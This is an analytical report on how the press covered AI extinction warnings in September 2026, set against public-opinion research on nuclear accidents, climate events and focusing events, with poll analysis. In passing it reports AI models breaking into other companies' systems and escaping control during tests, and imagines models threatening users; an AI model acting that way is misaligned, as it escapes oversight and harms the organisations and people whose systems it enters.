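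Fox also gave Coxon airtime to make his own case, but the commentary on its website was closer to Watters's view. In the opinion piece *BROADCAST BIAS*, published on 18 September, Graham (2026) called the rival networks' reporting a panic and compared it to past alarm about global warming.

British newsrooms reported the warnings as news. Lennard cites a BBC report on Hubinger's estimate and a *Guardian* report on the executives' calls for a slowdown. Philip Ball, a science writer, argued in *The New World* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He later argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. Two columns by one writer are weak evidence about the British press as a whole. In the *Irish Times*, Linehan complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage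 left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

### How the claim changed in the retelling

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Taken literally, this is a claim about what his colleagues think. Hubinger confirmed that he thinks so himself, though with a later deadline of 2036. His estimate of more than 10% is also compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive.

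The first stories focused on the complaint about the companies' conduct. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), published on 9 September, summarised Coxon as saying that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Within two days, coverage had shifted its emphasis to extinction. Marcus described Coxon telling Anderson Cooper of CNN that the human species might not be here in five years.

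Marcus thought that scenario absurd but valued Coxon's account of opinion inside the companies. He thought some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative and some lay outside Coxon's expertise, and that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between these. The distinction matters because the evidence for each part is different. Employees of two companies can testify to what they and their colleagues believe. Outsiders could check whether the companies are careless if they could see internal records. No witness can settle whether AI will kill everyone, because that is a forecast.

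Part of Coxon's warning became stronger as it passed through the press, although researchers who worry about dilution usually expect warnings to weaken. A viewer who heard only that AI might kill everyone by 2030 got a more frightening message than the one in Coxon's post, but did not hear the explanation of why well-informed people keep building something they fear.

### Why these warnings got through

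AI insiders, including company heads, had warned of disaster before 2026. In March 2023, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for a halt to work on more powerful systems. That same year, the chief executives of the major AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

Hubinger's reply was more unusual. When a former employee accuses a company, its managers normally deny the charge or decline to comment, and the reporter writes up a dispute. Hubinger, who was in charge of the relevant research, publicly agreed within a day and added a number. The story quickly reached television. On 9 September, PBS News' evening programme interviewed a *Wall Street Journal* reporter about it in *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

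The break-ins had made the warning easier to believe. By September 2026 two developers had disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems, whereas in 2023 none had. On 28 September, PBS News' *Nvidia announced a software tool to stop rogue AI* (2026) still attributed the "intensifying debate" partly to these incidents. But the main disclosures came in July and the surge did not begin until early September, so the incidents probably contributed to the surge without triggering it.

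The timing also suggests that the resignation alone would not have put AI at the top of all three newscasts. AI led them six days after the resignation, when Amodei's essay and Trump's response had turned one man's protest into a disagreement between the president and some of the world's richest companies. Newsrooms cover what a president says almost automatically. The pattern fits one of the conditions that Boydstun and her colleagues give for a media storm, amplification by powerful people, though one episode cannot show how much each condition contributed.

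The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI gave business reporters a reason to follow the story and let critics suggest a financial motive for the warnings. That motive fits Coxon less well, because he gave up a financial stake in Anthropic by leaving when he did. Public hostility to AI probably also increased coverage. Lennard notes that opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as the warnings arrived, so editors could expect an audience already inclined to distrust the companies.

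Robinson's resignation in October is a rough test of these explanations. He was also an insider with direct knowledge of safety work, and he left after the same incidents, but there is no evidence that his departure led the evening newscasts. This suggests that a credible insider is not always enough to produce a surge in coverage. His resignation may have drawn less attention because a second resignation is less surprising than the first, or because it involved no new quarrel with the president.

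It took confirmed break-ins, a resignation, a manager's agreement, pleas from rival chief executives and a presidential rebuttal for warnings about AI to lead the news in September 2026. Most warnings have none of these, so the September coverage isn't evidence that outlets usually give them much space.

### The charge of credulous reporting

Karl Bode, an American technology journalist, made the most forceful attack on the coverage. He published *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) on the day of the newscasts and extended the argument ten days later in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026).

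Bode's best point is that Coxon and Hubinger told the press what they believed without offering any result that would let an outsider judge whether extinction was likely. The break-ins show that companies can lose control of agents during tests, but that falls far short of showing that software could kill everyone. A reporter who goes from the first claim to the second has to explain the steps in between, and Bode thinks that outlets dependent on advertising skipped them because stories about the apocalypse attract clicks.

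Bode also argues that the press missed a better story, which is that American regulators no longer work and companies face few consequences for harm. Coverage seldom used words such as "corruption" and "deregulation", he says. A story about rogue software lets an outlet sound alarmed without confronting anyone powerful. Still, Bode accepts that criminals could use agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast.

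Some of Bode's criticism is inaccurate. Bode repeatedly says that the warnings described software gaining human-level awareness, but the posts that started the episode were about systems that improve themselves and companies that cannot stop racing. A program can do damage without being conscious. Bode also dismisses Coxon as someone who had worked at Anthropic for four months, omitting his longer time at OpenAI. Marcus, who agrees with Bode about extinction, corrected similar attempts to belittle Coxon's career.

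Reporters also have a good reason to report a belief without proof that it is true. If an airline's head of safety research said there was a one in ten chance that its planes would kill everyone aboard, reporters would publish that before anyone had checked the engineering. It is harder to decide what to write next. The obvious next step is to ask whether extinction could happen and how, as Brumfiel (2026) did for NPR on 15 September in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. The news site Zeteo published essays from both sides on consecutive days, the first by the researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real.

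Bode wrote on 24 September that nothing had changed and that nobody was slowing down. He was right about regulation, as the White House summit soon confirmed. But a few days later an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI can end the pause when it chooses, but the pause is still a larger response than Bode allowed for.

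His criticism is valid for any story that treated Hubinger's personal estimate as a measurement, but it does not mean that outlets should have ignored what Hubinger said.

### Whether danger sells the product

A second line of criticism concerns the companies more than the press. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies can justify the enormous sums investors have put into AI only by selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He adds that AI capable of that could surely also handle ordinary tasks such as work emails.

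Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio answered that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Others were harsher. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the sceptical essay in Zeteo's pair, argued that stories of escaping agents impress potential investors.

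There is some evidence against the view that the warnings were a sales pitch to investors. Lennard, who is sympathetic to that view, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the episode. Share prices move for many reasons and a few days prove little, but a successful pitch should have raised them. Investors may have been thinking about the regulation, lawsuits and delays that a dangerous product also brings.

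Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of empowerment and efficiency, which also suggests that companies prefer reassurance when they pay for the message themselves. Serazio could reply that commercials persuade customers to let AI into their lives, while warnings persuade them that it is powerful enough to be worth having. He may be right, but a theory that counts both cheerful and terrifying messages as marketing is hard to test.

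The criticism also fits some speakers much better than others. Chief executives who are preparing to sell shares have an obvious interest in seeming both powerful and responsible. Hubinger, however, said that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which is unlikely to attract investors before a listing. Coxon was leaving the industry and wanted development to pause, which would hurt the companies that critics say he was advertising.

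The Associated Press made the same distinction between Coxon and the companies. In a story of 27 September, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), AP reporter Garance Burke reported that the companies had seen Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. Experts and former government evaluators told her that the companies also appeared to want to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

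This suggests that the warnings are more likely to benefit AI companies through regulation than through sales. Rules that require expensive testing could keep smaller rivals out of the market, a possibility raised by people on both sides of American politics. Bonilla accused the networks of campaigning for "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, while Bode predicted protectionist AI laws. The suspicion is reasonable, but whether a rule would favor large companies depends on its details. Independent testing before release could burden the largest companies most if it applied only to the most capable models.

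Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that the debate was pushing aside present dangers such as AI systems that help armies kill people. Lennard makes the same complaint about data centres. No one appears to have checked whether stories on those subjects became rarer in September. Shoker also listed the hacking incidents among the neglected subjects, but the debate may have brought them more attention, since reports on Coxon's warning often mentioned them.

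### How long the surge lasted

AI stayed prominent for about three weeks, from Coxon's post on 8 September to the morning programmes of 30 September, which is longer than the average media storm in the *New York Times*. It was not the top story throughout. AI had been the lead on 14 September, but *Tom Llamas Covers Trump–Xi Summit, Miami Airport Scare, West Bank Attack* (De La Cruz, 2026), which summarises the *NBC Nightly News* of 24 September, lists AI safety after a storm in the north-east, a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and the Israeli prime minister's speech at the United Nations. The summary is a weak source, and its order may not match that of the broadcast.

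On the same day, Bode described Coxon's interview on Fox News as the tail end of the news cycle. The White House summit then briefly revived the story. In *We Are DOOMED*, Curtis Houck (2026), another NewsBusters writer, reports that George Stephanopoulos told ABC viewers the next morning that Trump had played down the risks and said the companies could police themselves. Houck accused ABC and CBS of treating claims about extinction as certain, but the sentence he quotes from Stephanopoulos refers only to "warnings that AI poses a threat to humanity", which accurately describes what people had said.

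By then much of the reporting was about politics. Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A reporter could cover those remarks, and the summit, without asking again whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

The midterm elections of 3 November were already competing with AI for airtime at the height of the surge. On 14 September Fox presenters were counting down the 50 days to the vote, and that week the network also covered the actress Sydney Sweeney, the rapper Macklemore, a murder trial and crimes by undocumented immigrants. Fox had its own reasons for those choices, so they are a poor guide to what replaced AI elsewhere. NBC seems to have begun putting the weather and foreign affairs ahead of AI well before the campaign's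 final month.

No one appears to have published a daily count of AI coverage for September and October, so the speed of the decline is unknown. It is also unclear whether the election pushed AI out of the news. Burke reported that the companies hoped to achieve political goals before the vote, and Watters had already portrayed the warnings as a Democratic scheme, so some coverage of AI probably continued as campaign news.

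## Whether one event changes public concern: evidence from other risks

Warnings about AI stayed prominent in the American news for about three weeks in September 2026, but that does not show that viewers became more worried, or that they were still worried a month later. Researchers have studied for decades how single events, such as nuclear accidents, hurricanes and the COVID-19 pandemic, affect public concern. Their work suggests that one event can shift opinion sharply within weeks, but that much of the change often fades within a year. It also suggests that the number of people an event harms poorly predicts how strongly the public reacts.

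### Social amplification and signal value

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation it released probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter rules and increased opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor can have such large effects, while people take little notice of proven causes of death such as smoking and radon gas in homes.

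They compared news of a risk to a signal that passes through amplifiers, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. These "stations" include scientists, journalists, campaign groups, government agencies and groups of friends. At each one, people notice only part of the information and interpret it, usually with mental shortcuts. They then judge what it means for their values, compare their view with the views of people around them, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.

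People are more likely to react strongly when coverage is heavy, experts disagree openly, the information is dramatic, or it includes words or images with powerful associations, such as mushroom clouds. Heavy coverage may increase fear even when it is balanced, because reassuring people is harder than scaring them.

The reaction then has its own effects, which can spread well beyond the original source. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%. An accident at one AI company could similarly damage trust in its competitors.

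The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of the paper's co-authors, had argued that an accident matters partly for its "signal value", meaning what people infer from it about future accidents. The public learns little new about trains from a crash that kills many people. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more alarm if people conclude from it that the operators do not understand the technology and that worse accidents will follow.

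In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues gave examples of events with potentially high signal value. People may conclude that managers are hiding a risk when officials resign on grounds of conscience, or that nobody is in control when waste spreads beyond a disposal site. Jacob Coxon's resignation fits the first example well, as the July 2026 break-ins by AI models fit the second.

The framework is better at organising the subject than at making predictions, and Kasperson and colleagues presented it as the beginning of a theory. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* notes a long-standing ambiguity over whether the coverage is out of proportion to the risk or the risk itself has grown. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. Critics who call the reaction to AI warnings a panic therefore need separate evidence of how large the danger is.

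### Three Mile Island

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty surveys carried out in the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, then fell again when the official inquiry reported in late October. By January 1980, nine months after the accident, it was 12 points, about half its original size.

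There was no second accident before the second fall, so an inquiry can evidently renew public doubts long after the event. This is one reason the timing of official reports on AI incidents matters.

Opinions about safety barely moved. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called nuclear plants very safe or somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the accident. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. A change between two polls therefore means little unless both used the same wording.

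How much an event appears to change opinion also depends on when the earlier poll took place. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* reports that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976, compared with 60% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of that increase probably came before the accident. Harris had already found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978, and a survey soon after the accident found almost no change from that figure.

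Abroad, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was far worse, killing 31 people in the short term and spreading radioactive fallout across Europe. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compared polls from eleven countries taken just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to nuclear power rose in all eleven, by around 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, but only 12 in France and six in the United States. Almost half of the increase remained after a year.

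Opposition rose most in countries where people received the most radiation. The correlation between a country's average dose and its rise in opposition was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Hohenemser and Renn concluded that the public had responded surprisingly rationally. The result is good evidence against the view that people simply panic, though it rests on a small number of countries. Countries with heavier fallout also tended to have more food restrictions and official warnings, so people may have been responding to those as well as to the radiation.

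Hohenemser and Renn also considered whose opinions had changed. Earlier research on Three Mile Island suggested that undecided people often become lasting opponents after an accident, while supporters waver and may return to their old view if the accident does not affect them personally. If so, an accident has the most lasting effect where many people are undecided. Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30% had answered "don't know" before Chernobyl, saw some of the largest initial increases in opposition.

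Analysts disagree about how much Chernobyl changed American opinion of nuclear power. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes an analysis of 26 years of polls in which opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, during the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Chernobyl had little effect. APS's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* says Chernobyl turned American ambivalence into firm opposition, which was still at 60% in 1999. The six-point rise that Hohenemser and Renn report fits the first account better.

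Within a month of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, pollsters had surveyed 23,331 people in 41 countries. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) analysed the results in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* and found that support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. The 51% figure is based on people's memory of their views before the accident, and Latré and colleagues believe this method probably exaggerated the change.

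| Accident | Measure | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | United States: supporters' lead over opponents of new plants | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points after nine months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yugoslavia: opposed to nuclear power | 42% | 78% | 66% after a year |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | United States: opposed to nuclear power | 43% | 49% | Still above 43% after a year |
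| Fukushima, 2011 | 41 countries, excluding Japan: support for nuclear power | 51% (recalled) | 46.5% | No matching survey |

The effect of Fukushima varied widely between countries. Support for nuclear power fell by 19 points in Iraq, 14 in China and one in Colombia, and did not fall in Spain. It fell further in countries near Japan, but that pattern disappeared when Latré and colleagues left out China, South Korea and Vietnam. Press freedom made no consistent difference, which fits poorly with the idea that coverage explains most of the reaction. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* also found that national characteristics explained little of the change. It found some role for a country's dependence on nuclear power, whereas Latré and colleagues found none.

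Global support for nuclear power later recovered somewhat. NS Energy reported on an Ipsos MORI poll in which support had improved since April 2011 in 21 of 24 countries but had fallen further in Japan, Poland and Spain. Opinion can also reverse over decades. Interfax's *Three-quarters of Russians believe modern NPPs safe* (2016) reported 58% support for nuclear power in Russia, up from 14% in 1990.

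Most of these polls measured support for nuclear power, not how worried people were or how important they thought the issue was compared with others. Someone can become more frightened of reactors and still support nuclear power because they want the electricity, so the polls may miss some changes in concern.

### Extreme weather and climate concern

Extreme weather provides more cases than nuclear accidents, which are too rare to show what happens when damaging events keep recurring. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) reports mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more concerned about climate change, and even weaker evidence that it changes climate policy.

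Individual studies help explain the mixed results. Magnus Bergquist and colleagues (2019) found that Floridians were more concerned after Hurricane Irma than before it. David Konisky and colleagues (2016) examined extreme weather across the United States and found a small increase in concern that faded with time. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied votes instead of survey answers and found that Californians who lived within five kilometres of a recent wildfire gave about five or six points more support to costly environmental measures, but mainly in Democratic areas. A nearby fire seems to strengthen the views of people who already link fires to climate change more than it persuades others.

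Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) asked what changes public opinion nationally. They combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern about climate change. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, advocacy, the economy and "elite cues", meaning signals from politicians such as public statements and votes in Congress.

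Politicians' cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed what politicians did and how the economy was doing. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national opinion. Carmichael and Brulle (2017) extended the data to 2013, estimated how much each influence acted through the others, and again found that politicians and media coverage played a central role.

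These findings are compatible with the local studies, because a hurricane can change minds in Florida without shifting a national average. They do not prove that politicians lead the public, because politicians also respond to voters and nine years of quarterly data provide only 36 observations. But they suggest that what party leaders said after the September 2026 warnings may have affected national opinion more than the incidents themselves.

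### A randomised test of news coverage

Big events attract both news coverage and public interest, so the effect of the coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the event. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, separated the two effects by arranging with news outlets to publish stories at random times.

The researchers recruited 48 outlets, mostly small, and ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. In each one, between two and five outlets agreed to write about a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one of them for the articles to appear. They then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

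Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, the articles generated about 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's total. The increase came partly from more people joining in. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for men and women. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles expressed.

The experiment by King and colleagues is the strongest evidence that coverage itself makes people discuss an issue, because they randomly chose the week in which the articles ran. It is especially relevant to AI hazards, which often reach the public through a few articles rather than an event that people witness. However, the effect had disappeared by about the sixth day. King and colleagues also mostly chose quiet weeks and excluded breaking news, so their articles faced less competition than a warning would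 during a war. They measured what people posted, not how worried people were.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber and others have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one worry grows, others shrink. If so, AI warnings compete with wars and prices for people's concern as well as for news coverage. COVID-19 was an unusually good test of this idea, because a major new worry reached almost everyone within weeks while the threat from climate change stayed the same.

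Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh (2022) found that Twitter users discussed climate change less as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. These findings could both be right if the pandemic drew attention away from climate change without making people less worried about it. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found better support for the idea that people have limited attention than for the idea that they have a limited capacity for worry. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended, if anything, to worry more about climate change too.

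During a war, someone may therefore stop reading and talking about AI but still tell a pollster that it worries them, because the question reminds them of it. A poll that measures salience would be more likely to detect this drop in attention.

### Near misses

Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from hazards and from incidents with limited harm, so how people respond to near misses may be more relevant than how they respond to disasters. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) defined a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In experiments, they told people about earlier near misses and asked them to make decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

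People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards. When the description made clear that disaster had almost happened, people became more cautious, even though the objective danger was the same. Narrow escapes therefore don't automatically teach caution, because they can also feel like proof of safety.

The polls after Three Mile Island are consistent with this. Resources suggests that the longer-term reaction was mild partly because the accident supported two opposite conclusions. Optimists pointed out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while pessimists believed only luck had prevented a catastrophe. People tended to choose the interpretation that matched their existing views on nuclear power.

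Anthropic's three intrusions of 2026 can be read in the same two ways, because the company found them itself but the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. A reporter can help readers choose between the two by asking what limited the damage. The case for reassurance is stronger if a safeguard stopped the model than if the model had no reason to go further.

### Why some events lead to new rules

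An event can change policy even if most people soon lose interest, provided officials act quickly. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. In work published in 1997 and 1998, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Birkland found that the political response to a disaster depended a good deal on whether organised groups already wanted change and could use the event to argue for it. The size of the disaster did not determine the response. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes. Hurricanes often did more damage than earthquakes, but no comparable group worked on them, so Congress concentrated on relief. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental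 groups helped break a long deadlock over oil spill laws. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990 and phased in double hulls for tankers.

The history compiled by AI Impacts contains similar contrasts. Revelations about unethical medical experiments, including the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis in Black men, led to an American law on research ethics in 1974. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped produce a global treaty within two years, although there had been no sudden disaster. But the possibility that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory did not significantly change the rules on virus research, even though the disease killed millions of people.

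AI Impacts also shows that an event can harm the reputation of an unrelated technology. Opposition to genetically modified food rose by more than ten points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved genetically modified crops. However, a list of famous cases is a biased guide to what usually happens, because events that changed nothing are easier to forget.

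The July 2026 break-ins were only partly a focusing event. They were sudden and some of them did harm, but the companies knew about them first and chose when to tell everyone else. The White House summit in September brought no announcement of new rules, but a delayed effect is still possible, because groups that want stricter rules can keep citing the break-ins.

### The dispute over warning shots

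AI safety writers have argued for years about whether a warning shot would lead governments to act. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Some use the term only for a catastrophe, while others include any event that makes people more concerned about a larger one. Under the second definition, every warning shot raises concern, because an event that doesn't is not counted as one.

The case for expecting warning shots to work is that companies are releasing large numbers of AI agents, and some will probably steal, deceive or cause damage visibly, well before any system could threaten humanity. Such failures would make an abstract forecast concrete. They would also create common knowledge, in which each person knows that others have seen the danger too. A politician who privately worries about AI may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, but after a public failure the subject becomes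 respectable. The evidence supports part of this argument, since opinion moved quickly after nuclear accidents and Birkland's work shows that an event can break a political deadlock.

Sceptics reply that people may not see an event as a warning. A warning shot is by definition less severe than the disaster people fear, so anyone inclined to dismiss the danger can say that nothing terrible happened. If a model threatens a user or breaks out of a test, the company can fix that fault and describe the problem as solved. After several such cases, the public may get used to them. The experiments by Tinsley and her colleagues give this argument real support, and the strike on the school in Minab shows how long the cause of an event can remain in dispute.

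The researcher Nate Soares also argued in a 2022 essay that if a pandemic did not persuade governments to ban dangerous research on viruses, a smaller AI disaster probably would not persuade them to control AI. The pandemic shows that mass death does not necessarily lead to a particular policy. But the comparison is imperfect because the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. An AI incident with a confirmed cause would give regulators a clearer reason to act.

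A warning shot could also push governments in the wrong direction. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 alarmed Americans, and their government responded by spending more on science and trying to overtake the Soviet Union. If a Chinese AI system caused the first major disaster, American politicians might decide to build more powerful systems faster instead of slowing down.

The sceptics are probably right that most minor incidents will change little by themselves. The optimists have better evidence that a serious, clearly explained incident could create an opportunity for new rules. Both views give advocates a reason to explain in advance what an incident would mean and to have a specific proposal ready.

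### What carries over to AI

Nuclear power is the closest comparison in several ways. In both fields, a few organisations operate complex systems that outsiders do not understand, and a small failure may suggest that a much larger one is possible. But most people have never operated a reactor, while many use a chatbot every day. That familiarity could make them less afraid of AI, or at least make a distant disaster harder to imagine. Reactors also stay in service for decades, so an accident remains relevant to those still running, whereas an AI company can say that the model involved in an incident is already obsolete.

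After Chernobyl, each country could use fallout to measure how much the accident had affected it. People near a contaminated field could reasonably worry more than people a thousand miles away. A failure in one company's test of a frontier model could reveal a weakness in systems used everywhere, but nobody can measure a person's exposure to it. Opinion about AI may therefore depend more on which experts and politicians people trust.

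That makes the climate studies useful, even though people can experience a heatwave but not a future AI takeover. In both cases the worst harm lies ahead, and someone has to explain how a present event relates to it. The political starting point is different, because American parties had taken opposing positions on climate change long before most of the weather events in these studies. Polls can show whether opinion on AI has divided as firmly. Some leading AI companies also publicly warn about their own technology, which makes it harder to deny the risk outright.

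The COVID-19 pandemic is a good guide to public attention during a crisis, but not to how people would react to a hazard found in testing. It closed schools, filled hospitals and produced a new death count every day, so governments had to respond before they agreed on its origin. An AI system that spread damage through hospitals or power grids could create similar pressure to respond. A model that broke out of a test and harmed nobody would create far less, even if it revealed the same danger.

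## Public opinion on AI before and after incidents

Quinnipiac University's national polls have asked Americans the same question three times since April 2025: whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The third poll took place in late September 2026, about ten days after warnings about AI led the evening newscasts. Repeated questions like this one are the best available test of whether the year's incidents changed opinion, because a poll taken only after an event can't show a change, and new wording can change the result more than the event did.

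### A question asked three times

In April 2025, 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good, 38% expected more good than harm, and 18% had no opinion, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026). The share expecting more harm had risen to 55% by March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It was 53% in the September poll (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

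The rise therefore came before most of the events that might seem to explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned in September. One major incident, the missile strike on the school in Minab, did fall within the period, less than three weeks before the March interviews began. But the first two polls were eleven months apart, and a lot else happened in that time.

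Answers to several other questions also became more negative between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Among employed people, 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. The share who had used AI to research something also rose, from 37% to 51%, while trust in the information it produces hardly changed. These changes look more like a general decline in opinion of AI, with jobs a central concern, than a reaction to any one incident.

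Much of the shift may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The "more harm" share rose by 11 points, while the "no opinion" share fell by seven and the "more good" share by four. These are net changes, so they don't show which individuals changed their minds. If undecided people did turn against AI, the shift could last, because research after Three Mile Island suggested that undecided people often become lasting opponents.

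The question is about daily life, not extinction. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can expect AI to do more good than harm next year and still fear what a much more capable model could do. Another person might think talk of extinction is absurd but expect AI to bring scams, worse schools and fewer jobs. An unchanged result in September is therefore only indirect evidence about whether Coxon's warning frightened people. Quinnipiac also asked about human survival in that poll, but reported no earlier result for comparison.

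### Which change is larger than sampling noise

Pollsters interview a sample of people, so two polls can give different results even if nobody has changed their mind. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and gave a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If it repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results should fall within 3.3 points of the true figure. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.6 points. Quinnipiac's is larger because it includes the "design effect", the precision a poll loses through weighting and the way it selects people.

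A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll, because both results contain error. If the two polls have margins m₁ and m₂ and interviewed different people, the margin for the change is:

m = √(m₁² + m₂²)

The September poll had 1,202 adult respondents, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). If its design effect was the same as in March, its margin of error would be about 3.6 points. The table also uses an assumed margin of 3.3 points for the April 2025 poll, the same as for the March poll.

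| Comparison | Change in "more harm than good" (points) | Margin for the change (points) | Larger than sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | +11 | ±4.7 | Yes |
| March to September 2026 | −2 | ±4.9 | No |
| April 2025 to September 2026 | +9 | ±4.9 | Yes |

The first result hardly depends on the assumption about the April 2025 poll. Chance could reasonably explain an 11-point rise only if that poll had a margin of error of more than ten points, which would mean a sample of about 140 people. National polls usually interview around a thousand.

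Given the margin of error, the two-point fall could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The September events could therefore have made a few more people expect harm without the poll detecting it. But the poll would clearly have detected a jump of around 30 points, like those in Finland and Greece after Chernobyl, and probably even a six-point rise like the one in the United States.

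The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger than the margin for either poll, but readers often compare the change with the single-poll margin. If two polls each have a margin of 3.3 points, the margin for the change is 4.7, so a four-point rise falls within it. These margins cover only the chance involved in who is sampled, and leave out other sources of error, such as people with strong views about AI being more willing to take part in a poll about it.

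### Other questions asked more than once

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, compares a survey from February and March 2026 with one from June and July. It has better data on how individuals' views changed, because 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the second survey had also taken part in the first.

In the first survey, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could also be chance. However, opposition to building new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%.

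Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect, because lasting differences between people largely cancel out. The margin of error for the change in views of AI's expected impact was about 4.8 points when Annenberg compared the two full samples, and about 3.7 when it measured the change in each person's own answer. Both methods showed a clear change in opinion on data centres but not on AI's expected impact.

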